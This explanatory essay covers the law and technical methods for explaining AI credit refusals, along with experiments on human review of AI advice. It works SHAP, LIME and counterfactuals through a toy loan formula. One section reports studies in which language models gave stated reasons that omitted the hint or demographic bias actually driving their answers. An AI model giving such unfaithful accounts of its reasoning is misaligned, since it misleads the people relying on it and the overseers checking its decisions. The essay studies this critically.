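American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot just cite its internal policies or say that she fell short of a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used from the report and explain her right to dispute errors.

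These notices can still give very little detail. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender could therefore give "account balance" as the reason, and the applicant with the missing deposit would not learn that the bank had recorded $4,000 instead of $14,000.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it took the view that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for its decisions. In 2023 it added that a lender may not choose the closest reason on a sample form if that was not the real reason. But circulars do not bind the courts, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. An applicant has a stronger argument under Regulation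 B itself, which requires accurate and specific reasons regardless of the guidance.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft was more demanding. It required a deployer to disclose any score that was a principal reason for an adverse decision, along with the personal data behind it. The notice had to identify anything the system had inferred about the person, such as her socioeconomic status from her job history and address. It also had to include any factor that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580. If information was missing, the deployer had to tell the person what else it needed to make a decision.

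She could also ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the sources of her data, including the name of each data broker. The notice had to include a link that led immediately to this information.

Some of the draft's own examples were weaker. A notice would have been specific enough if it gave the reason as "the applicant's health condition information". That tells the applicant what type of information counted against her, but very little about which record it came from or whether it was accurate.

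The draft also treated trade secrets very differently than the CJEU did. A deployer could withhold secret information if it told the affected person it was doing so. It did not have to submit the secret to anyone who could weigh that person's interests, which made the process quicker than the European procedure but much easier to abuse.

For an ordinary loan refusal, the draft would not have required a bank that sent the federal notice within 30 days to send a second set of reasons. The bank would only have had to add details about the system and the applicant's rights to correction and review, so the applicant might never see the score that the bank's own software gave her. The full Colorado notice mattered more where federal law requires no notice. The draft's examples included a bank that sends a credit card debt to collections and a landlord who sets a higher deposit.

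### What the deployer needs from its supplier

Even when the applicant's claim is against the bank alone, the bank cannot answer her without the developer's help.

Under Colorado's August draft, a deployer was in breach if it could not explain how the system had influenced the decision or how it had used the person's data, or if it could not accurately give the principal reasons. The draft excused a deployer for omitting details that the developer had not supplied, but not for omitting the principal reasons. A bank therefore had good cause to require in its contract that the developer provide a way to find those reasons, or to choose another developer.

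In Europe, the bank needs a similar contract for a different reason. Article 13 of the AI Act is vague about explanation, so the bank could be legally required to explain a score that its supplier had no clear duty to make explainable.

The contract should give the bank logs, a list of factors, and the ability to change one input and run the model again, so that it can answer "what if" questions.

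That can go wrong after an update. If the applicant refused in May asks for an explanation in September, the bank may run her file on the June version and get 0.91, which is above the cut-off and doesn't reproduce the refusal. To explain the May decision, the bank needs the developer to keep the old version working for as long as applicants can ask about decisions made with it.

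## Technical analysis: what explanation methods can and cannot show

A bank that must give a refused applicant its principal reasons can work out what each fact contributed if it uses a simple scoring formula. If it uses a model with hundreds of inputs, the developer usually supplies separate software that probes the finished model and summarises how it responds. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) describes this approach as the most prominent way of getting an explanation today.

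Three popular methods are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search. It is easiest to see what they do with a formula simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank scores applicants like this, with income in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who gets 500 or more:

*score* = 300 + 4 × *income* + 20 × *years employed* − 50 × *missed payments*

An applicant earns $30,000, has been in her job for two years and has missed one payment. Her score is 300 + 120 + 40 − 50 = 410, so the bank refuses her.

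### SHAP: dividing up the score

SHAP is an attribution method, meaning that it divides a model's output among its inputs. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Here the "winnings" are the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of some comparison group. The software works in three steps:

1. It calculates the average score of the comparison group.
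2. It replaces the group's values with the applicant's, one input at a time, and notes how far each replacement moves the average.
3. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages the movements.

As a formula, the attribution for input *j* is

*φ*(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *d* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs other than *j*, including the empty set. *v*(*S*) is the average score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*.

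Suppose the average applicant earns $40,000, has been employed for five years and has 0.4 missed payments, which gives a score of 540. Replacing the average income with the refused applicant's lowers the score to 500. Her two years of employment then lower it to 440, and her missed payment lowers it to 410. Substituting the values in any of the other five orders gives the same three changes because the formula simply adds the factors' effects. The attributions are therefore −40 for income, −60 for employment and −30 for the missed payment, so employment is the main reason for her low score.

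The bank could instead compare her with the average approved applicant, who earns $60,000, has been employed for six years, has 0.2 missed payments and scores 650. The attributions would then be −120 for income, −80 for length of employment and −40 for missed payments, so income would be the main reason, even though her file and the formula haven't changed.

In American law, the official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders compare an applicant with either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Two honest lenders could therefore use the same formula and send the same person different principal reasons.

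An attribution is also a poor guide to how the score would change if a fact changed. The missed payment has an attribution of −30 against the average applicant, but deleting it would raise the score by 50, because the average applicant has missed payments too. The gap can be larger when inputs interact. Suppose the bank subtracts another 60 points from applicants who have at least one missed payment and fewer than three years in their job. If SHAP uses a single average applicant as its baseline, it splits those 60 points equally between the two facts, so the missed payment's attribution becomes −60, but deleting the missed payment would now raise the score by 110.

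### LIME: fitting a simpler formula nearby

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") generates many fictional applicants who resemble the real one, runs the model on all of them, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues measure how far to trust it by the average squared difference between the formula's outputs and the model's for the fictional applicants.

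The bank's formula is already linear, so LIME recovers its weights exactly: 4 for each thousand dollars of income, 20 for each year employed and −50 for each missed payment. Someone who ranked the weights by size would conclude that the missed payment mattered most, which is a third answer. But the ranking depends on the units. If the bank recorded income in steps of $20,000, the weight for income would be 80 and income would rank first.

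The result also depends on how closely the invented applicants resemble the real one. If LIME uses the bank's approvals and refusals instead of its scores, and the bank would refuse every invented applicant, every weight is zero. This would correctly show that small changes don't affect the decision, but the applicant would learn nothing about why she scored below the cutoff.

### Counterfactuals: searching for a different decision

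A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision. Günther and colleagues formulate this as finding the change *v* with the smallest size ‖*v*‖ for which the model's decision on *x* + *v* differs from its decision on *x*, where *x* is the applicant's data.

The applicant needs 90 more points. She would get them with an income of $52,500, with 6.5 years of employment, or with no missed payment and two more years in her job. The software has to pick the smallest of these changes, although dollars and years have no common unit.

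Suppose the software can change only income and length of employment, since the missed payment is in the past, and it adds the two changes together. If the developer treats $10,000 as equivalent to one year of employment, the software recommends earning $22,500 more. If the developer treats it as equivalent to three years, the software recommends staying in the job for another 4.5 years. The applicant would probably take either recommendation as a fact about her finances, though it partly depends on a setting she never sees.

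### Four answers about one refusal

| Method | What it works out | Result for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, against all applicants | Why she scored below the average applicant | Mainly employment |
| SHAP, against approved applicants | Why she scored below the average approved applicant | Mainly income |
| LIME | How much the score changes with each input | 50 points per missed payment, 20 per year, 4 per $1,000 |
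| Counterfactual search | What would have got her approved | Income of $52,500, among other possibilities |

All four answers are correct. They differ because "Why did the bank refuse her?" has several meanings, and each method implicitly uses one. The differences matter in practice because a loan officer who sees "employment" may check when the applicant started her job, while one who sees "income" may look at her payslips.

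An explanation of a complicated model may also be inaccurate, or may change when someone adjusts the software's settings. Günther and colleagues cite research in which different explanation methods gave widely different results, and other work on building a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless. A regulator who sees only the explanations would have trouble detecting this.

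Researchers have added to the confusion by proposing new methods more often than they define what the methods are for. *Position* (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined any objective for explanations. The model may have misclassified some papers, but the gap is too large for a few errors to explain.

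A bank can remove some of the ambiguity by naming its comparison group. "Compared with people we approved, your income lowered your score most" is more honest than "Main reason: income" and only slightly longer.

### What one explanation reveals about the model

Readers usually want to use an explanation to predict something else, such as what a bank would decide if an applicant earned more. Günther and colleagues ask when such predictions are justified.

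They start with everything the reader already knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leading to a score. Many possible trees would give the applicant 410 points. Some of those would also produce the explanation she received. The explanation is *informative* if learning it can rule out some pattern of scores for other people. In symbols, if *F*(predict) is the set of models that fit her score, *F*(explain) is the smaller set that also fits her explanation, and *A* is a random sample of people, then the explanation is informative if, for some sample size,

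P( *F*(explain) allows fewer patterns of scores on *A* than *F*(predict) ) > 0

This is a weak requirement, since ruling out a single pattern is enough to meet it. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP doesn't meet it if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, meaning one with any number of successive tests. SHAP does meet it if the reader knows a limit on the depth. Without such a limit, collecting explanations for more people doesn't help, however many there are.

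How much the applicant can learn from the attributions depends on what she already knows about the bank's formula. If she knows that it only multiplies and adds, she can work out the weight for income. Her income is $10,000 below the average and its attribution is −40, so the weight must be 4 per $1,000. She can do the same for the other inputs and reconstruct how the bank scores everyone. If she doesn't know what kind of formula the bank uses, the same three attributions could come from a model that refuses people with an income of $53,000 and approves those with $52,500.

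Counterfactuals do better in theory. If the software guarantees that it has found the nearest approved case, the applicant knows that the bank would refuse anyone more similar to her than that case. But practical software searches by trial and error and stops at a case that is close enough, so it can't guarantee that no nearer one exists.

These proofs are about what a reader can conclude with certainty when the model might be arbitrarily complicated. A real bank's model has a finite size, which its developer knows. Günther and colleagues accept that the methods are useful for debugging, where an engineer can follow up a misleading hint with little effort, and they leave open whether an explanation could support conclusions that are merely probable. The result is therefore a much more serious problem for an applicant who gets only a SHAP chart than for the engineer who built the model. Ulrike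 von Luxburg, one of the paper's senior authors, draws on the result to question whether such explanations suit complex models in a legal context at all, in the abstract of a talk scheduled for this month, NeurIPS's *Why informative explanations only exist for simple functions* (2026).

### A missed payment that never happened

Suppose the applicant never missed a payment, but a clerk put another customer's record in her file. SHAP still gives the missed payment −30 against the average applicant, and LIME gives it a weight of −50. A counterfactual search may still suggest that she would have been approved with no missed payment and two more years in her job. Each method correctly describes how the formula used the record, but can't flag the mistake because it doesn't compare the record with what happened.

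Freiesleben and colleagues argue more generally that a conflict between an explanation and common sense is a weak reason to reverse a particular decision, because most models are wrong somewhere. Many scholars expect people to contest decisions by finding such conflicts. For example, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would increase an applicant's chance of approval, which seems absurd. Even if her common sense is right, the conflict proves only that the model is wrong about somebody similar to her, and its estimate for her could still be accurate. The same is true if a counterfactual shows that the bank would approve someone almost identical.

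To find out whether an error in her data affected the decision, she needs to be able to run the model again with different inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access. Without the missed payment, she scores 460 and is still refused. Their test for overturning a decision because of wrong data requires that correcting the data reverse the decision, so she would fail the test. If she earned $40,000, the correction would raise her score from 450 to 500 and she would pass.

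Even in the case where she fails, the correction reduces the income she needs from $52,500 to $40,000. A bank that sent her the original counterfactual would have given her bad advice, and could not have learned this from the explanation software.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want the bank to disclose how often equally good models would have disagreed about her. Suppose the developer could have trained ten models that performed equally well and differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, and that seven would refuse her and three would approve her. Whether or not she deserves approval, at least three of the ten are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

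This bound shows that her refusal depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a loan officer to read her file. It is not the probability that the refusal was wrong, because the calculation does not show which group of models is right.

The best reply to their argument is that an explanation can prompt someone to find an error that the explanation alone cannot reveal. The applicant has no reason to dispute a missed payment until she learns that the bank counted one against her. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that explanations can be a starting point, but a plain list of her data would work at least as well.

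An explanation can also reveal that the model relied on age, which may give the applicant a legal claim. But a score of zero for sex doesn't show that the model is free of sex discrimination, because other inputs can act as proxies for sex. Górski raises this problem about credit scores based on social networks and similar background data.

### The "regulatory fiction" argument

Górski argues that a bank can satisfy the law with technical explanations that leave the applicant no better off, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". Engineers designed most explanation methods to help other engineers improve models. When a bank passes the output on to an applicant, she gets a set of weights that she can't interpret, that may not match the model, and that don't tell her what to do.

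His evidence is suggestive. In earlier studies he cites, lawyers read texts in which software had highlighted the fragments that most affected its classification. The lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument, and were unsure what to make of the highlights. Tax lawyers reacted similarly. These findings may not apply to loan applicants, though, because the lawyers were reading unfamiliar output, and a bank could surely write a letter that is clearer than a page of highlighted fragments.

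*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, found that the explanations it showed them were hard to understand and lacked information. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning are too different. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco F. Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so.

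Sovrano and colleagues reply most directly to that review by trying to make the connection. Their legal expert sorted the AI Act's explanation requirements by who must receive an explanation and what it must cover. They then translated each requirement into technical properties: how faithfully the explanation reflects the model, how stable it is, and how complex it is. They noted whether the law makes each property mandatory or desirable, or leaves it open, and ranked explanation methods accordingly. This gives developers something to aim for, but the ranking compares methods, and a court will want to know whether a particular explanation was good enough.

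The explanation card, which Günther and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper, is the best answer to Górski. The developer first works out mathematically how far an explanation holds, then states the limits in plain language. Their example, from a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might.

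That is much more useful than a set of weights. It also shows that opening a checking account could lead to a loan being denied, an odd rule that few people would guess. For the applicant who scored 410, a card could state that any income of $52,500 or more would be enough if she stays employed and misses no further payments.

Górski anticipates something like this and objects that instructions for reading an explanation add another layer of bias. The developer writes the card and has an interest in making its model look sensible. But anyone with access to the model can check the card by entering incomes above $52,500 and seeing whether the model approves them all. The kind of justification Górski prefers, which a bank can write after the decision, is harder to test. A justification backed by a card that a regulator can test would serve applicants best.

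Neither the card nor the justification would reveal the clerk's mistake. The card describes how the model treats the recorded data, and the justification can include a wrongly recorded missed payment, worded as confidently as any accurate fact.

### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that for high-stakes decisions developers should build models that people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones. According to Günther and colleagues, she called in 2019 for an end to after-the-fact explanation methods because they can be "misleading and often wrong".

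The bank's formula is a model of this kind. An applicant who disputes the missed payment can add back 50 points and see that she would still fall short. The formula itself is the explanation, so she doesn't have to rely on separate software that might describe the model inaccurately.

SHAP gave two different main reasons for the refusal even though the formula was fully readable. A readable formula shows exactly what the model does, but the bank still has to choose which comparison to use when it picks out a few principal reasons.

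For data in tables, such as income and payment history, simple models seem only slightly less accurate than complex ones, though lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven types of generalised additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An additive model fits a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a person can look at the curve for income and see how many points each salary adds.

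Banks appear to have reached a similar view. Górski reports survey evidence that they tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, and says this matches his own experience. This preference also fits the finding that many different models often perform about equally well, since one of them may be simple.

This evidence doesn't show that readable models are always as good. A difference too small to matter in a benchmark could mean thousands of wrong decisions at a lender with millions of customers, and the results don't apply to X-rays or free text. Most loan officers also couldn't follow an additive model with 300 curves, even though it is open to inspection, and Górski points out that even simple statistical models are readable mainly to people with some training. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions based on structured data,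 but calls them necessary but not sufficient for people to contest decisions.

Without settling the general question, a developer can train a readable model and an opaque one on the same past loans and count how many more defaults the opaque model would have caught. If the difference is three in 10,000 loans, the developer will struggle to justify the extra opacity. If it is 200, the bank has a real choice to make and should see the figure before deciding.

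### Language models that state their own reasons

A bank might instead give the whole file to a language model and ask for a recommendation with reasons. The model might write that the applicant's employment history is too short for a loan of this size. This explanation is much easier to read than a SHAP chart and comes close to the justification Górski wants.

SHAP has faults, but it calculates its answer from how the model behaves when its inputs change. A language model's stated reason is more text from the same model, with no guarantee that it matches what determined the recommendation. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* warns that language models used to explain other systems may also produce reasons that are persuasive but unfaithful. That risk is easier to manage because staff can compare the explanation with the figures it was supposed to describe, whereas they have no such figures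 when the language model made the recommendation itself.

Researchers test a model's stated reasons by adding something to the prompt that could change its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked the reasoning the model had written before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models gave other reasons for an answer that the hint had produced.

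A loan file may contain clues to the applicant's sex or ethnic origin. Karvonen and Marks tested hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). When they added realistic details about the employer, several leading models recommended interviews at rates that differed by up to 12% between demographic groups, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models could infer these characteristics from clues as slight as the college on a CV, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

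Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current one would leave out its real reasons, but the same method can be used to test it. A bank could take 1,000 loan files, change only the applicant's age from 32 to 62, and run both versions. If approvals fell from 600 to 540 and the stated reasons never mentioned age, the bank would know that the reasons omitted a factor that had turned at least 60 approvals into denials. It would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model.

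Górski's comparison with judges is partly apt, because people's stated reasons can also differ from their actual reasons. A reviewer can check whether a language model's stated reasons are true and whether they support the refusal under the bank's lending rules, just as an appeal court checks a judge's reasons. If the reasons fail either check, the bank should reverse the decision, whatever caused it.

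Until a bank has tested its model's stated reasons against the model's behaviour, it can't present them as the reasons for its decision. Regulation B requires the principal reasons for a refusal to be accurate, and the EU's Court of Justice held in Dun & Bradstreet that a company must explain the procedure it actually applied. A plausible reason that played no part in the decision meets neither requirement. The bank should treat untested reasons as suggestions for an officer to check and not copy them into the refusal letter.

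The bank could more safely have the language model read the payslips and fill in the applicant's income, years employed and missed payments. A readable formula would then calculate the score and provide the reasons for it. The model might still misread a payslip, but an officer could check a recorded income of $30,000 against the payslip much more easily than they could work out why the model rated the applicant a bad risk.

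## Controlled experiments: do explanations help people correct a system's errors?

A loan officer who receives a system's reasons, whether from SHAP or a language model, still has to decide whether to follow its recommendation. Researchers can test whether reasons help by giving them to some people and not to others, then comparing the two groups' decisions. They need to measure the overall quality of those decisions as well as the number of mistakes caught, because a reviewer can catch many of the system's mistakes and still make decisions worse overall by overriding correct recommendations.

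### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose a loan system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. An officer reviews them all and corrects 40 of the wrong ones, but also overturns 45 (5%) of the 900 right ones. Errors rise from 100 to 105, of which the officer missed 60 and introduced 45.

A bank that counted only corrections would think this officer was doing well. A colleague who corrects just 20 wrong outputs, and overturns 1% of the right ones, would look half as useful but would leave only 89 errors. To compare them, the bank has to measure both the share of wrong outputs each officer corrects, *c*, and the share of right outputs each officer spoils, *f*. If *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, review reduces errors only when

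*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

If the system is wrong 10% of the time and the officer corrects 40% of its errors, the officer can wrongly change at most 4.4% of its correct outputs before overrides add more errors than they remove. This limit falls as the system becomes more accurate. Over 1,000 cases, an officer who corrects 40% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct outputs would reduce errors from 300 to 215 if the system were wrong 30% of the time, but increase them from 20 to 61 if it were wrong 2% of the time. The formula counts all errors equally, so a hospital more concerned about missed cancers than false alarms would need to weight them.

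The same sums work on real data. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a tool called CORA, which answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also imply how CORA would have done without them:

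| Who answered | Wrong answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 215 |
| CORA alone | 92 |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 128 |

The physicians were more accurate with CORA than without it, but less accurate than CORA alone. They ended up right in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (34%), and wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right (10%).

Most clinical trials test whether a system helps a doctor. Laws on override are instead based on the hope that a person will improve on the system, and an experiment can easily support one idea without supporting the other. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. A language model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians working without it. Physicians with access to the model made little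 use of the good advice available to them, and their median score was 76%, against 74% for the unaided group.

Given these results, an experiment should report how the system performs alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the reviewers added anything. The results don't justify removing the doctor, since an exam question contains all the information needed to answer it and a patient's case doesn't. A loan officer may also know something that isn't in the file.

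### Professionals who knew that the system discriminated

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to the loan example. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for it in the summer of 2023.

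To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. The same people received a small sum that tripled in value and chose how much to send back, which stood in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

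Each professional chose between 12 pairs of applicants, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third worked alone, a third with the fair model and a third with the generic one. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant and, beside each characteristic, plus or minus signs derived from LIME to show how it had counted. Someone using the generic model might see two pluses beside "male" and two minuses beside "female". The researchers also told these users that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

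The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Working alone, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians.

The models influenced the professionals only weakly. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A weak influence can still do harm if it is always in the same direction, and here it was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men.

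Participants had both an explanation and a warning, but neither led them to discount the discriminatory model more than the fair one, which is worrying for anyone who writes instructions for overseers. The result may be less worrying than it looks, because the discriminatory model was also more accurate (91.7% against 84.5% for the fair model in the lending task) and better predictions earned more money. Some participants may have understood the warning and followed the model anyway, as a real loan officer with a sales target might.

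The experiment can't show whether the plus and minus signs helped, because everyone who had a model saw them. No group used the generic model without the warning, either.

The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) addresses that request and recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Both ideas are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

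Participants in a University of Washington study followed biased advice more closely. They picked three of five job candidates to interview, with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices mirrored the bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

Perhaps people have no general tendency to follow or reject a system's advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Three of the studies suggest that experts accept advice that agrees with what they already think and doubt the rest. An officer who does this would override a system often enough to look independent, while letting through errors that match the officer's own prejudices.

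### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers have studied wrong advice more directly, by planting errors and counting how many doctors accept them. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

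| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but the best group still got more than half of these cases wrong.

Doctors trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

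The physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap averaged 14 points over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was closer to 28 points.

This trial doesn't show that the course was useless, since every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done worse.

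Some doctors resist wrong advice much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without help from a real model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The researchers counted 12 observations, about a tenth of the model's errors, in which adopting a wrong prediction did harm. In another 20 observations, accuracy fell after the pathologist saw the model's output, but these did not meet the researchers' strict definition of that harm.

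Differences in study design explain at least part of the contrast with the mammogram results. Dratsch and colleagues chose the errors themselves and made them far more common than the lung model's. The tasks also differed. Romeo and Conti report that people rely on a machine more when its output is hard to verify. By that logic, a loan officer should be fairly good at noticing that the software has misread a payslip, but much worse at noticing that an applicant's score of 0.86 should have been 0.93.

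### Adding an explanation

If wrong advice misleads people, an explanation might reveal that it's wrong. It might also make the advice more convincing. Experiments have found both.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Thirteen measured whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with an AI system. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This count is crude because it gives small studies the same weight as large ones, but it offers little support for the idea that explanations generally help.

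The averages also don't show how explanations affect clinicians when the system is wrong. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations lowered their trust in wrong advice, as the tools' designers hope. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of systematically biased recommendations. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

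One of the most favourable recent results looks weaker on inspection. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output as a bare diagnosis, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis.

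But GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, getting 80% of the cases right compared with 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw reasoning also had better advice. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the radiologists who saw reasoning still did better. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit from reasoning, although this also removed cases where the advice might have mattered most.

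The most relevant measure for override is how often the radiologists went along with GPT-4 when both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. They did so 30.6% of the time with a bare diagnosis and 30.4% of the time with full reasoning. With the ranked list, they accepted its wrong first choice 80% of the time. The cases differed between formats and were few, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors, but these results give that claim little support.

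Citations can likewise make people more likely to accept a system's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether each of CORA's sources supported its answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. When physicians started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they switched 76.9% of the time if they judged that at least one source supported CORA, and 34% of the time if they judged that none did. When they started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 8 of 23 cases if they saw support and in 23 of 25 if they saw none.

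Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random, so some of this gap may exist because physicians who already found CORA's answer plausible judged its sources more favorably. Either way, a source that seems to support a wrong answer is a bad sign for loan software that cites "bank statement, page 3" beside each reason.

Explanations seem most likely to help when checking them is easier than redoing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes and found that explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions. According to Romeo and Conti, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh effort against benefit, so they value an easy explanation more when the task itself is hard. A loan officer can check "income read as $3,000 a month from this payslip" in a few seconds, but would take longer to understand a chart of 87 attributions than to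 understand the file.

Explanations can also be too simple. Romeo and Conti cite one study in which complex explanations overloaded people and another in which very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. The payslip example is useful because it points to something the officer can look up, not because it is short.

Jackson and colleagues found two studies that compared explaining a system with explaining a decision. In one, clinicians performed better with explanations of the particular case than with a description of the model and its overall performance. In the other, they agreed with the AI more, which is an improvement only if the AI was right.

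### Confidence signals, warnings and deciding first

A system can warn reviewers that an output may be wrong, rather than explain the output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations available. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated the rating from the judgements of three language models from different families.

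The physicians with these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Since they received both signals together, the trial can't show which one worked. The case-by-case light seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure doesn't identify which three recommendations to doubt.

A bank could copy the idea by scoring each applicant with several independently built models and sending the officer the files on which they disagree. That would probably work less well than in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors in the advice, and planted errors may be easy for other models to detect. If the bank's models were all trained on the same past loans and all underrate self-employed people, they would agree and the light would be green.

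Confidence displays can also backfire. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which showing clinicians the system's certainty improved their diagnoses overall but worsened them when the system was highly certain.

Other experiments changed what people knew, what they saw or when they had to think. The table gives some results from Romeo and Conti's review.

| What the researchers varied | Participants and task | Result |
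|---|---|---|
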